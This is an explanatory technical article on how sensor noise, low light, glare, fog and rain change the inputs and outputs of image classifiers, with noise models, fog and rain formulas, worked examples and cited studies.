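# How noise, low resolution and lighting affect image classifiers in open environments

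## What it means for a classifier's belief to be random

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and picks a label for it from a fixed list, such as "deer", "dog" and "fox". Phones use classifiers to sort photographs, driver-assistance systems use them to tell pedestrians from signposts, and ecologists use them to count the animals that pass a camera trap. Most classifiers are neural networks, which are long sequences of arithmetic operations whose constants, called weights, are set by training on pictures that people have labelled. The label a classifier picks depends on the object in front of the camera, but also on dim light, fog, distance and the camera's own electronic noise, which all alter the pixels and can therefore change the label.

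The input is a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel for the strength of red, green and blue. From this grid a network with K possible labels computes K raw scores, the logits z_1 to z_K, and the softmax formula then turns the scores into probabilities:

b_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)]

The result, a list b of K positive numbers that sum to 1, is called the classifier's belief about the picture, though the term doesn't imply a mind. The classifier answers with the label that has the largest entry. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for deer, dog and fox give a belief of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 10 to all three logits doesn't change the belief, because only the differences between them matter. The margin, which is the gap between the largest logit and the next largest, therefore determines the odds between those two labels. A margin of 1 gives odds of about 2.7 to 1. A margin of zero is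 a tie, and the answer changes once the rival's logit is even slightly larger.

### The same file gives the same belief

Nothing in this calculation is random. Training involves chance, but the weights normally stay fixed afterwards. Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, reran five public models, four of them image classifiers, and got logits that matched to the last bit. None of the labels for 7,854 test images changed when the batch size changed or when the work moved to a graphics processor at full precision.

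There are exceptions, most of them small. Computers round after each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. According to *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026), such differences are harmless while the margin is large and become visible only when they change the leading label. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), one network operation, on an input with repeated index values, gave identical results in 10,000 runs on NVIDIA chips and three different results on AMD chips. Compressing a network to 8-bit arithmetic has a bigger effect. Four of the image-classifier conversions that Rane tested kept their overall accuracy but changed 2.4% to 4.1% of the labels. In one case the original network gave the label "golden retriever" a score of 0.14 and "cocker spaniel" 0.12, while a converted version gave them 0.12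 and 0.16. But a converted network is in effect a different function, and whoever releases it can compare it with the original first.

The larger source of randomness is image capture, before the network runs. Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, fixed a phone in place and photographed a water bottle twice, about a second apart. The two photos look identical to the eye, but the same classifier labelled one "bubble" and the other "water bottle". Running the classifier again on either file would give the same label as before, so the randomness came from which file the camera happened to produce.

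### The image-formation equation

Tsuei, Golatkar and Soatto (2021), in *Scene Uncertainty and the Wellington Posterior of Deterministic Image Classifiers*, describe a photograph with one line:

x = h(g, S) + n

The scene S consists of the animal, the hillside, and the shape and colour of everything in view. The nuisance variables g, such as lighting, fog density, distance and camera position, change the picture but not the correct label. The function h produces an ideal image from S and g, like a graphics engine. Adding sensor noise n gives x, the picture that reaches the classifier. The classifier f then produces the belief b = f(x) = f(h(g, S) + n).

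*Steps Toward a Theory of Visual Information* (Soatto, 2008) gives an older and more general version. It separates nuisances that can in principle be undone, such as a shift of viewpoint, from those that destroy information, such as an object that blocks the view. It also treats n more broadly, as the sum of everything the model leaves out. What counts as a nuisance depends on the task. Fog density is a nuisance for a program that names animals, but a program that reports visibility at an airport needs to measure it.

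This variation is exogenous noise, meaning that it comes from the surroundings or the camera, not from the object's class, the classifier or an attacker. The word "exogenous" comes from causal modelling. *A Causal Framework for Aligning Image Quality Metrics* (Drenkow and Unberath, 2025) presents a diagram in which lighting, exposure, aperture and weather cause the image, and the image causes the prediction through a deterministic network. An exogenous term represents any influence on a variable from outside the diagram. In the equation above, both g and n carry exogenous noise.

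If the scene S and the classifier f are fixed but g and n are random, the picture x is a random variable, and so is b, even though f itself contains no randomness. b therefore has a mean, a spread and a label-change probability, which is the chance that a new picture of the scene gets a different label from the one the classifier gives it most often. Tsuei et al. estimate such quantities by counting over many pictures of a scene. They use the term "Wellington Posterior" for the distribution that one would have to guess from a single picture.

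Take three frames of one deer at the far side of a field. The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is the real arithmetic.

| Frame | Deer | Dog | Fox | Deer logit minus dog logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Thin haze | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Haze and a passing cloud | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.19 | −0.53 |
| Mean | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.16 | |

The animal is the same in all three frames, but the probability for deer has a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of about 0.16, and one of the frames gets the wrong label. A person who saw only the third frame's result would see a belief of 0.51 for dog and no sign that the other frames were classified differently. Three frames are far too few to estimate any of these quantities well.

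A laboratory experiment isolates the effect of n. In *Machine vision with small numbers of detected photons per inference*, Ma, Laydevant and colleagues (2026) displayed a picture of a shirt and lit it with 16 patterns in turn, so faintly that the detector caught less than one photon per pattern on average. They took 30 such readings of the same picture under the same settings, and a small network turned each reading into scores for ten kinds of clothing. In the six readings shown in full, the top label was "Shirt" five times and "Coat" once. For a picture of trousers, the 30 outputs were almost identical. The light was far dimmer than in any ordinary photograph, and the system was built for it, so the experiment shows how noise can change the output but not how large the effect is in daylight. Tsuei's version of the equation assumes that n is Gaussian with the same variance everywhere, but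 Ma and colleagues point out that simple additive noise stops being an adequate description once photons arrive one at a time.

The trousers also show that the spread depends on the object as well as on the conditions. *Semantic-level Decentralized Multi-Robot Decision-Making using Probabilistic Macro-Observations* (Omidshafiei, Liu and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a flying robot that sees an object several times, plotting each three-class belief as a point in a triangle. The points scatter over nearly the whole triangle for one class, while the classifier is accurate almost every time for another. *Bayesian Fields* (2025) extends the idea to CLIP, a large model that scores how well a picture matches a phrase, by treating each score as a noisy, view-dependent reading of an ideal score.

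### Where degradation enters

The single letter h hides a long chain of events. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, divide it into four stages, which follow the light from the scene to the computer:

- The surroundings: fog, snow, frost, or droplets and dirt in front of the lens.
- The optics and the sensor: poor focus, motion during the exposure, random noise in the pixels.
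- Image processing inside the camera: wrong colour balance, lost resolution, the blocky traces of JPEG compression.
- Transmission: dropped frames, memory faults, a damaged cable.

*Bridging the Gap Between Computational Photography and Visual Recognition* (2019) describes the same sequence of causes and adds the time of day and people who step into view. Sorting by cause matters because damage that looks similar can behave differently. Poor focus, motion and excessive noise removal all blur a picture, but focus blur depends on depth, motion blur depends on speed and shutter time, and processing blur is often the same across the whole frame. Becker and colleagues warn that a system that withstands one kind of blur may fail under another.

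The way a photograph is processed can change whether a classifier gets it right. Cidon and colleagues took raw photographs from two phones and developed each with two different programs. For 14% of the images, the classifier was right on one version and wrong on the other. Saving the raw photographs in four common file formats produced such disagreements for nearly 10% of the images, though accuracy stayed between 53.9% and 55.2% across the formats. They found no evidence that the phones' processors or operating systems contributed much. Development and compression add no further randomness if the phone and its settings are known, but they become part of the random g when the make of phone is unknown or the camera adjusts its processing to each scene.

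The equation adds sensor noise at the end of this chain, although the noise actually enters in the middle. Smoothing and compressing a noisy picture does not produce the same file as compressing a clean picture and then adding noise. The equation is still a useful summary if n is taken to mean the noise that remains after processing.

### Weights, attacks and reported probabilities

Much of the literature on "uncertainty" in neural networks concerns the weights. Training the same network twice, on slightly different data or from a different random start, produces two classifiers that may disagree about the same image file. That disagreement reflects what the training data did not determine, and researchers estimate it by training many networks or by randomly switching off parts of one network at each run. Exogenous noise changes the image while the weights stay fixed. More training data should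 make the retrained networks agree more closely, but it does not add light to a dark photograph. It helps against exogenous noise only in so far as it makes f less sensitive to the changes that noise produces. Tsuei and colleagues classify the methods by what each one measures uncertainty against. By that standard, measuring against camera noise alone is still too narrow, because it leaves out everything in g.

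An attacker changes the picture too, often imperceptibly, but chooses the change to fool the classifier, whereas fog and photon noise occur independently of it. Researchers who study attacks ask whether a harmful change exists within some small distance of the picture, while those who study exogenous noise measure how often harmful changes occur. A network can do badly against attacks and still do well under exogenous noise, because a random change to 150,000 pixel values seldom points in the worst possible direction. Becker and colleagues leave attacks out of their taxonomy because they consider them different in nature and purpose. Cidon and colleagues argue that in many applications, ordinary differences in hardware and software cause the vast majority of unstable answers.

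The probability that the classifier reports does not measure this variation, though it is easily mistaken for such a measure. In the clear frame above, 0.62 is not the chance that the next frame will be labeled "deer". A network could report 0.95 for deer in one frame and 0.95 for dog in the next, while another could report 0.45 for deer in all weather and never change its label. Still, labels tend to vary more when the reported probability is low. In the phone experiment, pictures whose label changed from phone to phone mostly had low probabilities, about equally low for right and wrong answers. But a noticeable group had a very high probability on one phone and a low one on another, and for these a single picture does not show that the label is unstable.

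People usually want reported probabilities to be calibrated. A classifier is calibrated if the answers to which it assigns 80% probability are right 80% of the time, and likewise at every other level. Modern networks trained in the standard way tend to be heavily overconfident until their probabilities are corrected. Calibration describes a whole collection of pictures, so even perfect calibration implies little about repeated views of one scene. If half the pictures in a test show deer and half show dogs, a classifier that always returns 0.5 and 0.5 is perfectly calibrated and its probabilities have no spread, but it is useless for telling the two animals apart.

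### What an open environment adds

Calibration also holds only for the mix of conditions in the collection. Suppose engineers train and test a classifier on pictures from summer afternoons, then install it on a road that is often foggy. The pictures look different, but the right label for each object stays the same. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) defines this kind of change, called covariate shift, as one where the distribution p(x) of the inputs changes between training and use while p(y|x), the probability of each label given the input, does not.

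The second half of that definition is an approximation for degraded pictures. A pale grey blob may be a white sheep at dusk or a grey dog at noon. If dusk pictures become more common, the correct probability of "sheep" for those same pixels goes up, even though the animals themselves have not changed. The definition fits well when the picture is clear enough to identify the object, and less well as the picture degrades.

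*Open-environment Machine Learning* (Zhou, 2022) contrasts closed environments, where the important factors stay constant, with open ones, where they change. Zhou's example is a forest disease monitor that engineers build from summer readings and expect to work all year. According to Zhou, simulating the possible changes and training on them works only when people know, or can at least estimate, what will change and how, and in most practical tasks they do not. Open environments can also include new classes and new sensors, but when the list of labels and the camera are fixed, only the distribution of g changes. Although an engineer can measure a camera's noise n on a bench, nobody can list every combination of fog, glare, dirt and distance that will occur on a public road, or say how often each will occur.

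A classifier's label-change probability, even when measured in a careful experiment, depends on how often each condition occurs. Suppose that a classifier changes its label on 2% of frames in clear air and on 30% in fog. If fog is present 5% of the time, the overall figure is 3.4%; if it is present 40% of the time, the figure is 13.2%, although the classifier and the object are the same. Tsuei and colleagues explicitly set aside the question of whether the conditions they sampled are a fair selection, and in an open environment it may have no complete answer.

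The conditions do not change arbitrarily from one moment to the next. Zhou notes that learning would be impossible if they did, and that in many real tasks the latest observation resembles the ones just before it. For a camera, this regularity can make averaging frames less useful. Photon noise is new in every frame, so ten frames of the deer contain ten separate draws of n, and their average varies less than any one of them. But fog can stay over the field all morning, and then the ten frames contain roughly one draw of g.

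## Low light, glare and sensor noise

Light arrives as separate photons at irregular moments, so a steady lamp that sends a pixel 100 photons per exposure on average may send 93 during one exposure and 108 during the next. This variation is called shot noise, and no improvement in cameras can remove it.

The camera adds noise of its own while it turns light into numbers. The European Machine Vision Association's standard for testing cameras, EMVA (2021), describes the steps. Photons hit a pixel during the exposure, and a fraction of them release one electron each. A capacitor converts the electrons' charge to a voltage, an amplifier increases the voltage, and a converter rounds the result to a whole number. A raw file stores these numbers before the camera's software turns them into an ordinary picture.

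### Shot noise and read noise

The size of shot noise follows from counting. Divide the exposure into m time slots, so short that none holds more than one electron. If the pixel collects N electrons on average, each slot has a probability p = N/m of holding one. The count in a slot is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its variance (the mean squared distance from the average) is p(1 − p). The slots are independent, so their variances add up to mp(1 − p) = N(1 − N/m). As the slots get shorter, m grows without limit and this total approaches N. The count n then follows the Poisson distribution:

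P(n) = N^n · e^(−N) / n!

If a pixel collects N photons on average, the variance of the count is also N, so its standard deviation is √N. Four times as much light doubles this noise but halves it relative to the signal.

Read noise comes from the amplifier and the other circuits, and is present even with the lens cap on. Engineers usually state its standard deviation r in electrons. It doesn't depend on the photons, so its variance r² simply adds to N, and the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is

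SNR = N / √(N + r²)

EMVA's version also includes the error from rounding, which is usually small. With r = 3 the formula gives:

| Electrons N | Shot noise √N | Total noise | SNR | Share of variance from read noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 100.04 | 99.96 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10 | 10.4 | 9.6 | 8% |
| 4 | 2 | 3.6 | 1.1 | 69% |

Read noise hardly matters in good light, but it dominates when a pixel collects only 4 electrons, and a single pixel can then barely distinguish dark grey from black. Chen and Perona, in *Scotopic Visual Recognition*, a paper on classifying pictures from very few photons, estimate that a pixel needs 10,000 to 100,000 photons to give a clean 8-bit value. Goesele, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Imaging for All-Day Wearable Smart Glasses*, use a common rule of thumb that pictures are acceptable at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 and excellent at 40. Even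 a perfect sensor would need 100 photons per pixel to reach the first level and 1,600 to reach the second.

Better electronics can reduce the read noise, r. *proto-Lightspeed* (2026) reports a read noise of 0.29 electrons in the quietest mode of an astronomy camera. That would raise the SNR at 4 electrons from 1.1 to almost 2, which is the maximum possible at that signal (√4).

### The Poisson-Gaussian model

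A raw file stores numbers that are proportional to electron counts. If each electron adds a units to the stored value, the average signal is s = aN and the shot noise has variance a²N, which equals a·s. Read noise contributes a constant b. This gives the usual model of sensor noise, the Poisson-Gaussian model:

variance = a · signal + b

Engineers find a and b by photographing an evenly lit surface twice at each of many exposures. They estimate the variance from the difference between the two frames, because subtracting one from the other removes the fixed differences between pixels. A plot of variance against mean brightness should be a straight line with slope a and intercept b.

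Bhatt and Kaiser (2025), in *Closing the Real-to-Synthetic Gap with SNIC*, fitted this line for two Sony cameras and two cameras of an iPhone 11 Pro, using photographs of a poster board on a shaded outdoor wall. For the iPhone's main camera at one sensitivity setting, the line explained 99.95% of the variation in the points. But as they raised the sensitivity further, the iPhone's slope levelled off, which is impossible if the slope, *a*, measures amplification. The phone was smoothing uniform areas even in its raw files, while textured areas photographed at the same settings kept their noise. A good fit on a uniform surface therefore doesn't guarantee that a simulation will add the right amount of noise to a textured one, such as an animal's fur. Bhatt and Kaiser corrected the slope with textured photographs, then ran a noise-removal program on real and simulated noisy pictures from the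 main camera. The program's scores on the real and simulated pictures differed by 5.33 decibels when the simulation used the manufacturer's noise figures, and by 1.89 decibels when it used Bhatt and Kaiser's.

*HDR-Polar1K* (2026) gives a more detailed calibration of one Sony industrial sensor, whose pixel values run from 0 to 4,095. Median read noise was 0.8 units at the lowest gain (amplification), 7.5 at 24 decibels and 118 at 48 decibels. The two higher gains multiply the signal by about 16 and 250, but read noise grew only about 9-fold and 150-fold, so it was roughly 40% lower relative to the signal than at the lowest gain. Pictures taken at high gain look noisy because little light reached the sensor, not because of the amplification.

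The same calibration showed that part of the read noise was the same across each pair of rows, which produces faint horizontal stripes. Up to 24 decibels, the simulated variance was within 16% of the real variance, but at 48 decibels it was up to 22% too low in dark frames. The noise model in *Physics-based Noise Modeling for Extreme Low-light Photography* (2021) replaces the Gaussian distribution of read noise with one whose shape parameter controls how often extreme values occur, and the model in *ELVIS* (2025) includes vertical stripes as well as horizontal ones.

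### Why equal noise misrepresents dark pictures

Many robustness tests use the simpler method of adding Gaussian noise of the same strength to every pixel. A strength of 50 electrons is about right for a pixel that collects 2,500 electrons, but it is only half the real noise for a pixel that collects 10,000. For a pixel that collects 100, it is nearly five times the real noise and gives an SNR of 2 instead of 9.6.

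Darkening a daylight picture by dividing its pixel values leaves too little noise. Dividing 10,000 ± 100 electrons by 100 gives 100 ± 1, but a pixel that collected 100 electrons would vary by ±10. The correct method is thinning, which keeps each recorded electron with a probability of 1/100. The remaining count still follows a Poisson distribution, with the right mean and noise.

Pais, Faccio and colleagues (2026), in *Making the Discrete Continuous*, thinned raw street photographs and gave them to a program that finds people. They scored the program by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards both finding people and locating them accurately. It scored 0.30 on real dark photographs, 0.31 on thinned ones and 0.33 on ones that had only been dimmed, with standard deviations of 0.01 to 0.02. Dimming alone slightly overstated how well the program performed on real dark photographs.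 The difference is small, but not all of these scenes were extremely dark.

### From raw file to finished picture

The Poisson-Gaussian model describes raw sensor values, but most classifiers receive processed images. EMVA's method assumes that each pixel's noise is independent of the noise in other pixels. According to the standard, colour reconstruction, noise removal and sharpening break that assumption.

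Each pixel sits behind a single red, green or blue filter, so software estimates the two missing colours from neighbouring pixels, a step called demosaicing. In the simplest method, a missing green value is the average of four measured green neighbours. If each neighbour has independent noise with standard deviation σ, the noise in the average has standard deviation σ/2 and a correlation of 0.5 with the noise in each neighbour. The noise in the finished picture therefore varies in strength in a fine pattern and is partly correlated between neighbouring pixels.

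Noise-removal software averages over larger areas, which lowers the noise but spreads what remains into soft blotches and can erase fine texture such as fur. JPEG compression divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. A rounding error in one pattern changes all 64 pixels in the block.

Gamma, the curve that brightens dark tones for display, works on each pixel separately, so it creates no correlation between pixels, but it changes the size of the noise. For example, with a gamma exponent of 1/2.2, a read noise of 3 electrons and a bright exposure in which white is 10,000 electrons, the noise on a scale of 0 to 255 is about 1.2 for a tone at half of full brightness and 1.5 for one at 1%. Treating noise as equal across tones is therefore a fair approximation for a well-lit finished picture. With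 a hundredth of the light and gain raised to match, the same two tones have noise of about 13 and 27, so the approximation fails when the noise is strong enough to matter.

Correlation matters because image networks combine neighbouring pixels. Averaging n pixels whose noise has a correlation ρ between every pair gives a variance of

σ² · [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

Averaging 16 pixels with independent noise cuts the noise's standard deviation to a quarter. If the noise in each pair of pixels has a correlation of 0.2, averaging cuts it only to a half. A network can therefore average away the independent noise that a test adds to a finished picture more easily than the correlated noise left by a real camera.

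### Shutter time, aperture and gain

Three settings determine how bright a picture turns out. Shutter time is how long the sensor collects light, aperture is the width of the lens opening, and gain, which photographers set through the ISO number, is the amplification afterwards. Only shutter time and aperture change the number of photons. Goesele and colleagues give an upper limit for that number:

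N = k · (D/f)² · p² · t · E

Here D is the width of the lens opening, f the focal length, p the width of a pixel, t the shutter time, and E the light falling on the scene in lux. The constant k depends on the colours of the light and the pixel's filter, and on how much light the scene reflects. For a mid-grey surface, a green pixel one micrometre wide and a typical phone lens, the formula gives about 51 photons per lux per second of exposure. A living room has about 50 lux, a bright office 500 and a sunny street 50,000.

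The table assumes that the light falls from 800 lux to 50 lux while the aperture stays fixed. It also assumes that every photon releases an electron, that read noise is 3 electrons, and that an animal crosses the picture at 400 pixels per second.

| Light | Shutter time | Gain | Electrons | SNR | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 lux | 2.5 ms | ×1 | 102 | 9.7 | 1 pixel |
| 50 lux | 2.5 ms | ×16 | 6 | 1.6 | 1 pixel |
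| 50 lux | 10 ms | ×4 | 26 | 4.3 | 4 pixels |
| 50 lux | 40 ms | ×1 | 102 | 9.7 | 16 pixels |

All four pictures have the same average brightness. A camera with automatic exposure chooses among such settings without passing them to the classifier, so a change in light also changes the noise, the blur or both. Measuring only average brightness would not reveal these changes. In the image-formation equation, the lighting in g affects both the ideal image and the distribution of n, and the camera's choice of settings alters both again. The ImageNet-ES photographs, described in a later section, were taken with a real camera at different values of these settings.

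Camera movement limits the shutter time even when the scene is still. Goesele and colleagues analysed head movements in 100 recordings from people wearing camera glasses. With pixels that each cover a thirtieth of a degree, fewer than 35% of frames would blur by no more than one pixel at a shutter time of 5 milliseconds. To keep half the frames within that blur limit and still reach a signal-to-noise ratio of 10, the glasses needed a shutter time of 2.6 milliseconds and about 800 lux, more than a bright office provides. Robots have the same problem. In *LOVON* (2025), an object detector on a running legged robot missed its target in many frames although it remained in view.

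Collecting more light does not always improve recognition. In *JOCA* (2025), one automatic exposure method lengthened the exposure to reduce noise, but the added motion blur made object detection worse. A method that accounted for blur used shorter exposures and higher gain.

A wider aperture avoids the extra motion blur but narrows the range of distances that appear sharp. Doubling the aperture's width lets in four times as much light. Goesele and colleagues calculate that a fixed-focus lens with a 2-millimetre aperture can match the sharpness of human sight only beyond about 2 metres. A 1-millimetre aperture can achieve half that sharpness for everything beyond about 40 centimetres.

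Raising the gain can help a classifier even though it adds no light. When Pais and colleagues reduced the number of electrons per pixel in their photographs without changing the gain, the detector's score fell from 0.30 in bright light to 0.10 at 14 electrons per pixel and to zero at 3. When they raised the gain to compensate, it scored 0.26 at 14 electrons and 0.20 at 3. The electron counts were the same in both tests, so much of the failure came from pixel values lower than those in the detector's training data, not from noise. A test that leaves the gain fixed can therefore exaggerate the effect of noise.

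### Errors that averaging does not remove

Shot noise and most read noise have a mean of zero, so averaging 100 frames of a still scene cuts them to a tenth. Many other lighting and sensor effects shift pixel values in a consistent direction or destroy information, and averaging doesn't remove them.

One such shift comes from the sensor. Even in darkness, a sensor records a small positive value called the black level, and the camera subtracts a stored estimate of it. Mohammadi, Honari and colleagues (2026), in *Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind*, point out that this estimate is often slightly wrong because the true black level varies with temperature and shutter time. In very dark photographs, which software may brighten by a factor of 100 or 200, the error becomes a visible colour cast. They compared two noise-removal networks on Nikon photographs brightened by a factor of 200. The network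 trained with random black-level errors as an added kind of noise scored 40.20 decibels, while the one that first estimated a single error for the whole picture and subtracted it scored 42.82.

Replacing negative pixel values with zero, known as clipping, can brighten dark areas even when the noise itself averages zero. For a truly black pixel with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, clipping raises the average to about 0.4σ. Mohammadi and colleagues found this fault in a widely used set of phone photographs, whose creators had clipped each frame before averaging the frames together. Later colour correction amplified the colours unequally, so dark areas turned purple in pictures that were meant to be free of noise.

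**Saturation** is clipping at the bright end. A pixel can hold only so many electrons, and the converter has a largest number. The standard model is

y = min(x, y_max)

where x is the value that an unlimited sensor would record and y_max is the largest value it can store. If the limit is 10,000 electrons, areas that should give 20,000 and 40,000 look identical, and no later processing can separate them. Saturated pixels also have almost no noise, since they hold the same maximum value in every frame. A white patch of sky may therefore hide an object behind a very stable picture, and the classifier's belief can be equally stable and wrong.

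Cameras can reduce saturation by combining exposures. Each still scene in HDR-Polar1K was captured in 192 raw frames at different exposures, so that every working pixel was unsaturated in at least one. In moving scenes, objects shift between frames, and *AdaptiveAE* (2025) accounts for this when choosing the shutter speed and ISO for each shot. *Anti-Aliasing Snapshot HDR Imaging Using Non-Regular Sensing* (2026) avoids the delay between frames by mixing large and small pixels on one sensor. The small pixels collect less light, so they saturate later.

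**Glare** is stray light from a bright source, scattered across the image by the lens, dust or a dirty windscreen. A common model blurs the ideal image with a function that has a sharp centre and wide, faint tails, so each bright point adds a little light everywhere. Far from the source, this added light is nearly a constant offset. Suppose a pixel on a deer collects 1,000 electrons and one on the hillside behind it collects 800. Ignoring read noise, the difference of 200 is 4.7 times its standard deviation of √1,800. If glare adds 5,000 electrons to each pixel, the difference stays the same but its standard deviation rises to √11,800, and the ratio falls to 1.8. If automatic exposure then cuts the light to a quarter to protect the highlights, the ratio falls to 0.9. Software could subtract a known offset, but not the shot noise from the extra light.

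**Lens flare** consists of distinct streaks, rings and coloured spots that form when light bounces between the glass surfaces inside a lens. Simulators either trace those reflections or add a photographed flare pattern to a clean picture, ideally using raw values before clipping. The pattern moves in a regular way as the camera turns, so neighbouring frames contain nearly the same false shapes.

**Shadows** multiply instead of adding. Outdoors a surface receives direct sunlight and scattered skylight, and a simple model for its brightness is

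x = ρ · (m · E_sun + E_sky)

where ρ is the share of light that the surface reflects and m runs from 0 in full shadow to 1 in full sun. If the sun supplies 80% of the light, a pixel that would collect 1,000 electrons collects 200 in shadow. With a read noise of 3 electrons its SNR falls from 31 to 14. The edge of the shadow can also look like the outline of an object, and it stays there however many frames the camera averages.

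**Coloured light** is usually modelled as multiplying the red, green and blue channels by separate factors, and white balance divides by estimates of those factors. If the light contains little blue, the camera must amplify the blue channel and its noise together. Three factors cannot always correct the colours, because surfaces differ in how much of each wavelength they reflect. HDR-Polar1K used separate colour corrections measured for direct sun, shade and fluorescent lamps, and some scenes were still adjusted by hand. Under a sodium street lamp, whose light is nearly all one shade of yellow, a red coat and a green coat may differ only in brightness, and white balance cannot recover their colours.

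## Fog, rain, snow, distance and low resolution

Fog consists of tiny water droplets that scatter light. They scatter some of an object's light away before it reaches the camera, and they scatter daylight from all around into the camera's line of sight. Distant objects therefore look both fainter and greyer. The standard model gives the value I of a pixel in fog as

I = J · t + A · (1 − t)

where J is the value that the pixel would have in clear air and A, the airlight, is the brightness of fog too thick to see through. The transmission t is the fraction of the object's light that reaches the camera. If t is 0.3, a pixel on a deer combines 30% of the deer's clear-air value with 70% of the fog's.

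To find t, divide the fog into thin layers. A layer of thickness s removes a fraction βs of the light that enters it, where the attenuation coefficient β measures how dense the fog is. Light from d metres away crosses d/s layers, and each layer passes on a fraction 1 − βs. As the layers get thinner, the product of these fractions approaches

t = exp(−βd)

*Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017) used these two formulas to add fog to a large collection of street photographs, and the method became a standard way to simulate foggy roads.

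If the deer and the hillside behind it are at nearly the same distance, the airlight term is the same for both and cancels when one pixel is subtracted from the other. The difference that remains is t times the difference in clear air, so the transmission t is the fraction of the contrast that remains. Meteorologists define visibility V as the distance at which t falls to 5%, which gives β = ln(20)/V, or about 3/V. When visibility is 200 metres, β is about 0.015 per metre. At 100 metres, t is exp(−1.5), so about 22% of the contrast remains, and at 20 metres 74% remains.

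### Why fog acts as noise

The same β, d and A always produce the same foggy picture from the same clear one. Fog acts as noise only because these quantities vary and the classifier isn't given their values. If visibility ranges from 150 to 300 metres across several mornings, a deer at 100 metres keeps between 14% and 37% of its contrast, while a deer at 20 metres keeps between 67% and 82%. A small percentage change in β causes a percentage change in t that is βd times as large, so the relative uncertainty in t grows with distance.

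Software that knew all three quantities could solve the first formula for J:

J = [I − A · (1 − t)] / t

This restores the contrast, but dividing by t also multiplies the sensor noise, by about 4.5 when t is 0.22. Without sensor noise or rounding, fog of known density would destroy no information.

Simulators have to estimate d and A from each clear photograph. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, compared two ways to estimate distances. One network filled in the gaps between laser measurements, with a typical error of 1.9 metres for objects within 120 metres. The other, Depth Pro, used only the photograph and had an error of 3.9 metres, which changes t by only 6% in fog with 200 metres of visibility. Lasers get no reflection from the sky, and the laser-based network estimated that parts of it were only 40 to 50 metres away, where such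 fog would leave about half the contrast. Mohamed and Huang chose Depth Pro, despite its lower accuracy at close range, because it estimated that the sky was more than 2 kilometres away, where any fog hides it.

They also measured the airlight in more than 2,000 real daytime photographs of fog. Fog droplets are large enough to scatter all colours about equally, and the red, green and blue values were nearly the same. The average brightness was about 0.64 in one collection and 0.85 in the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. Simulators that take the airlight from a clear sky make the fog too blue. Mohamed and Huang use equal values for the three colours and keep the brightness between the two averages.

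Real fog also drifts in patches, so a sum of β along the line of sight replaces the product βd, and two animals at the same distance can have different transmissions. Some simulators imitate this by varying β with Perlin noise, a smooth random pattern. At night a single airlight value no longer works, because each lamp lights the fog around it. *AutoWeather4D* (2026) adds up the scattered light from every source, using a formula in which droplets scatter most of the light in nearly its original direction.

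A photograph alone is rarely enough to determine the true transmission, t. *From Fog Chamber to Aircraft Window* (2026) describes an experiment with theatrical fog in a chamber 114 millimetres long. Although the researchers knew the distance exactly, they did not estimate t because they had not separately calibrated the display, the camera's response, the exposure and the brightness of the fog.

### Rain

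Raindrops measure 0.1 to 10 millimetres and fall at up to 10 metres per second, according to *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain* (2019). Unlike fog droplets, the nearest raindrops are large enough to show up individually, but most do not. Tremblay, Halder and colleagues calculated in *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather* (2020) that with one car-mounted camera, only 1.24% of the drops in heavy rain (50 millimetres per hour) would cover a pixel or more. The rest form a veil that follows the fog formula, with a β that grows with the rainfall rate.

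A nearby drop leaves a streak because it moves while the shutter is open. A drop 2 millimetres wide falls at about 6.5 metres per second, so in 5 milliseconds it travels some 33 millimetres, or 16 times its own width. It covers any one pixel for only about 0.3 milliseconds, which is 6% of the exposure. The pixel's value is then

0.94 × background + 0.06 × drop

A raindrop gathers light from a field of view of about 165 degrees, which often includes the bright sky. If the drop is five times as bright as the background, the streak it leaves in the image is about 25% brighter than its surroundings. The same drop barely shows against the sky. A shorter shutter time makes streaks shorter but more opaque.

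To simulate rain, Tremblay and colleagues first estimate the distance of each pixel and add the veil, then calculate the path of every drop wider than 1 millimetre. For each visible drop, they take a matching computer-rendered streak from an existing database, stretch it to fit the path, adjust its brightness to the surrounding light and blur it if it is out of focus. Finally, they restore the picture's average brightness, as automatic exposure would.

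This physics-based method controls the rainfall rate but leaves the road dry. Tremblay and colleagues therefore also trained a generative network to turn clear photographs into rainy ones, using clear and rainy examples from different scenes. On a scale from 0 to 1, 67 people rated the realism of the rain at 0.77 for real photographs, 0.68 for the generative network, 0.44 for the physics-based method and 0.52 for the two combined. The network produced the most realistic simulated rain, but it had flaws that matter for testing. It offered no control over the amount of rain, added the reflection of a pole that did not exist, and blurred whole pictures, probably because many of its training photographs had drops on the lens.

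In *Rain Beyond Streaks*, Tijink, Tolstobrov and colleagues (2026) simulate wet surfaces without training a network to do it. Their program finds the ground, mirrors the scene onto it and blurs the reflection vertically. It then adds puddles shaped by Perlin noise, fog, and ten layers of rain streaks at different distances. They tested the effects on two networks that label every pixel of a street scene. The largest drop in accuracy came from adding reflections to the streaks and fog, and adding puddles lowered it slightly more. Reflections mainly alter the road, so they may matter less to a classifier that receives only a cropped picture of an animal.

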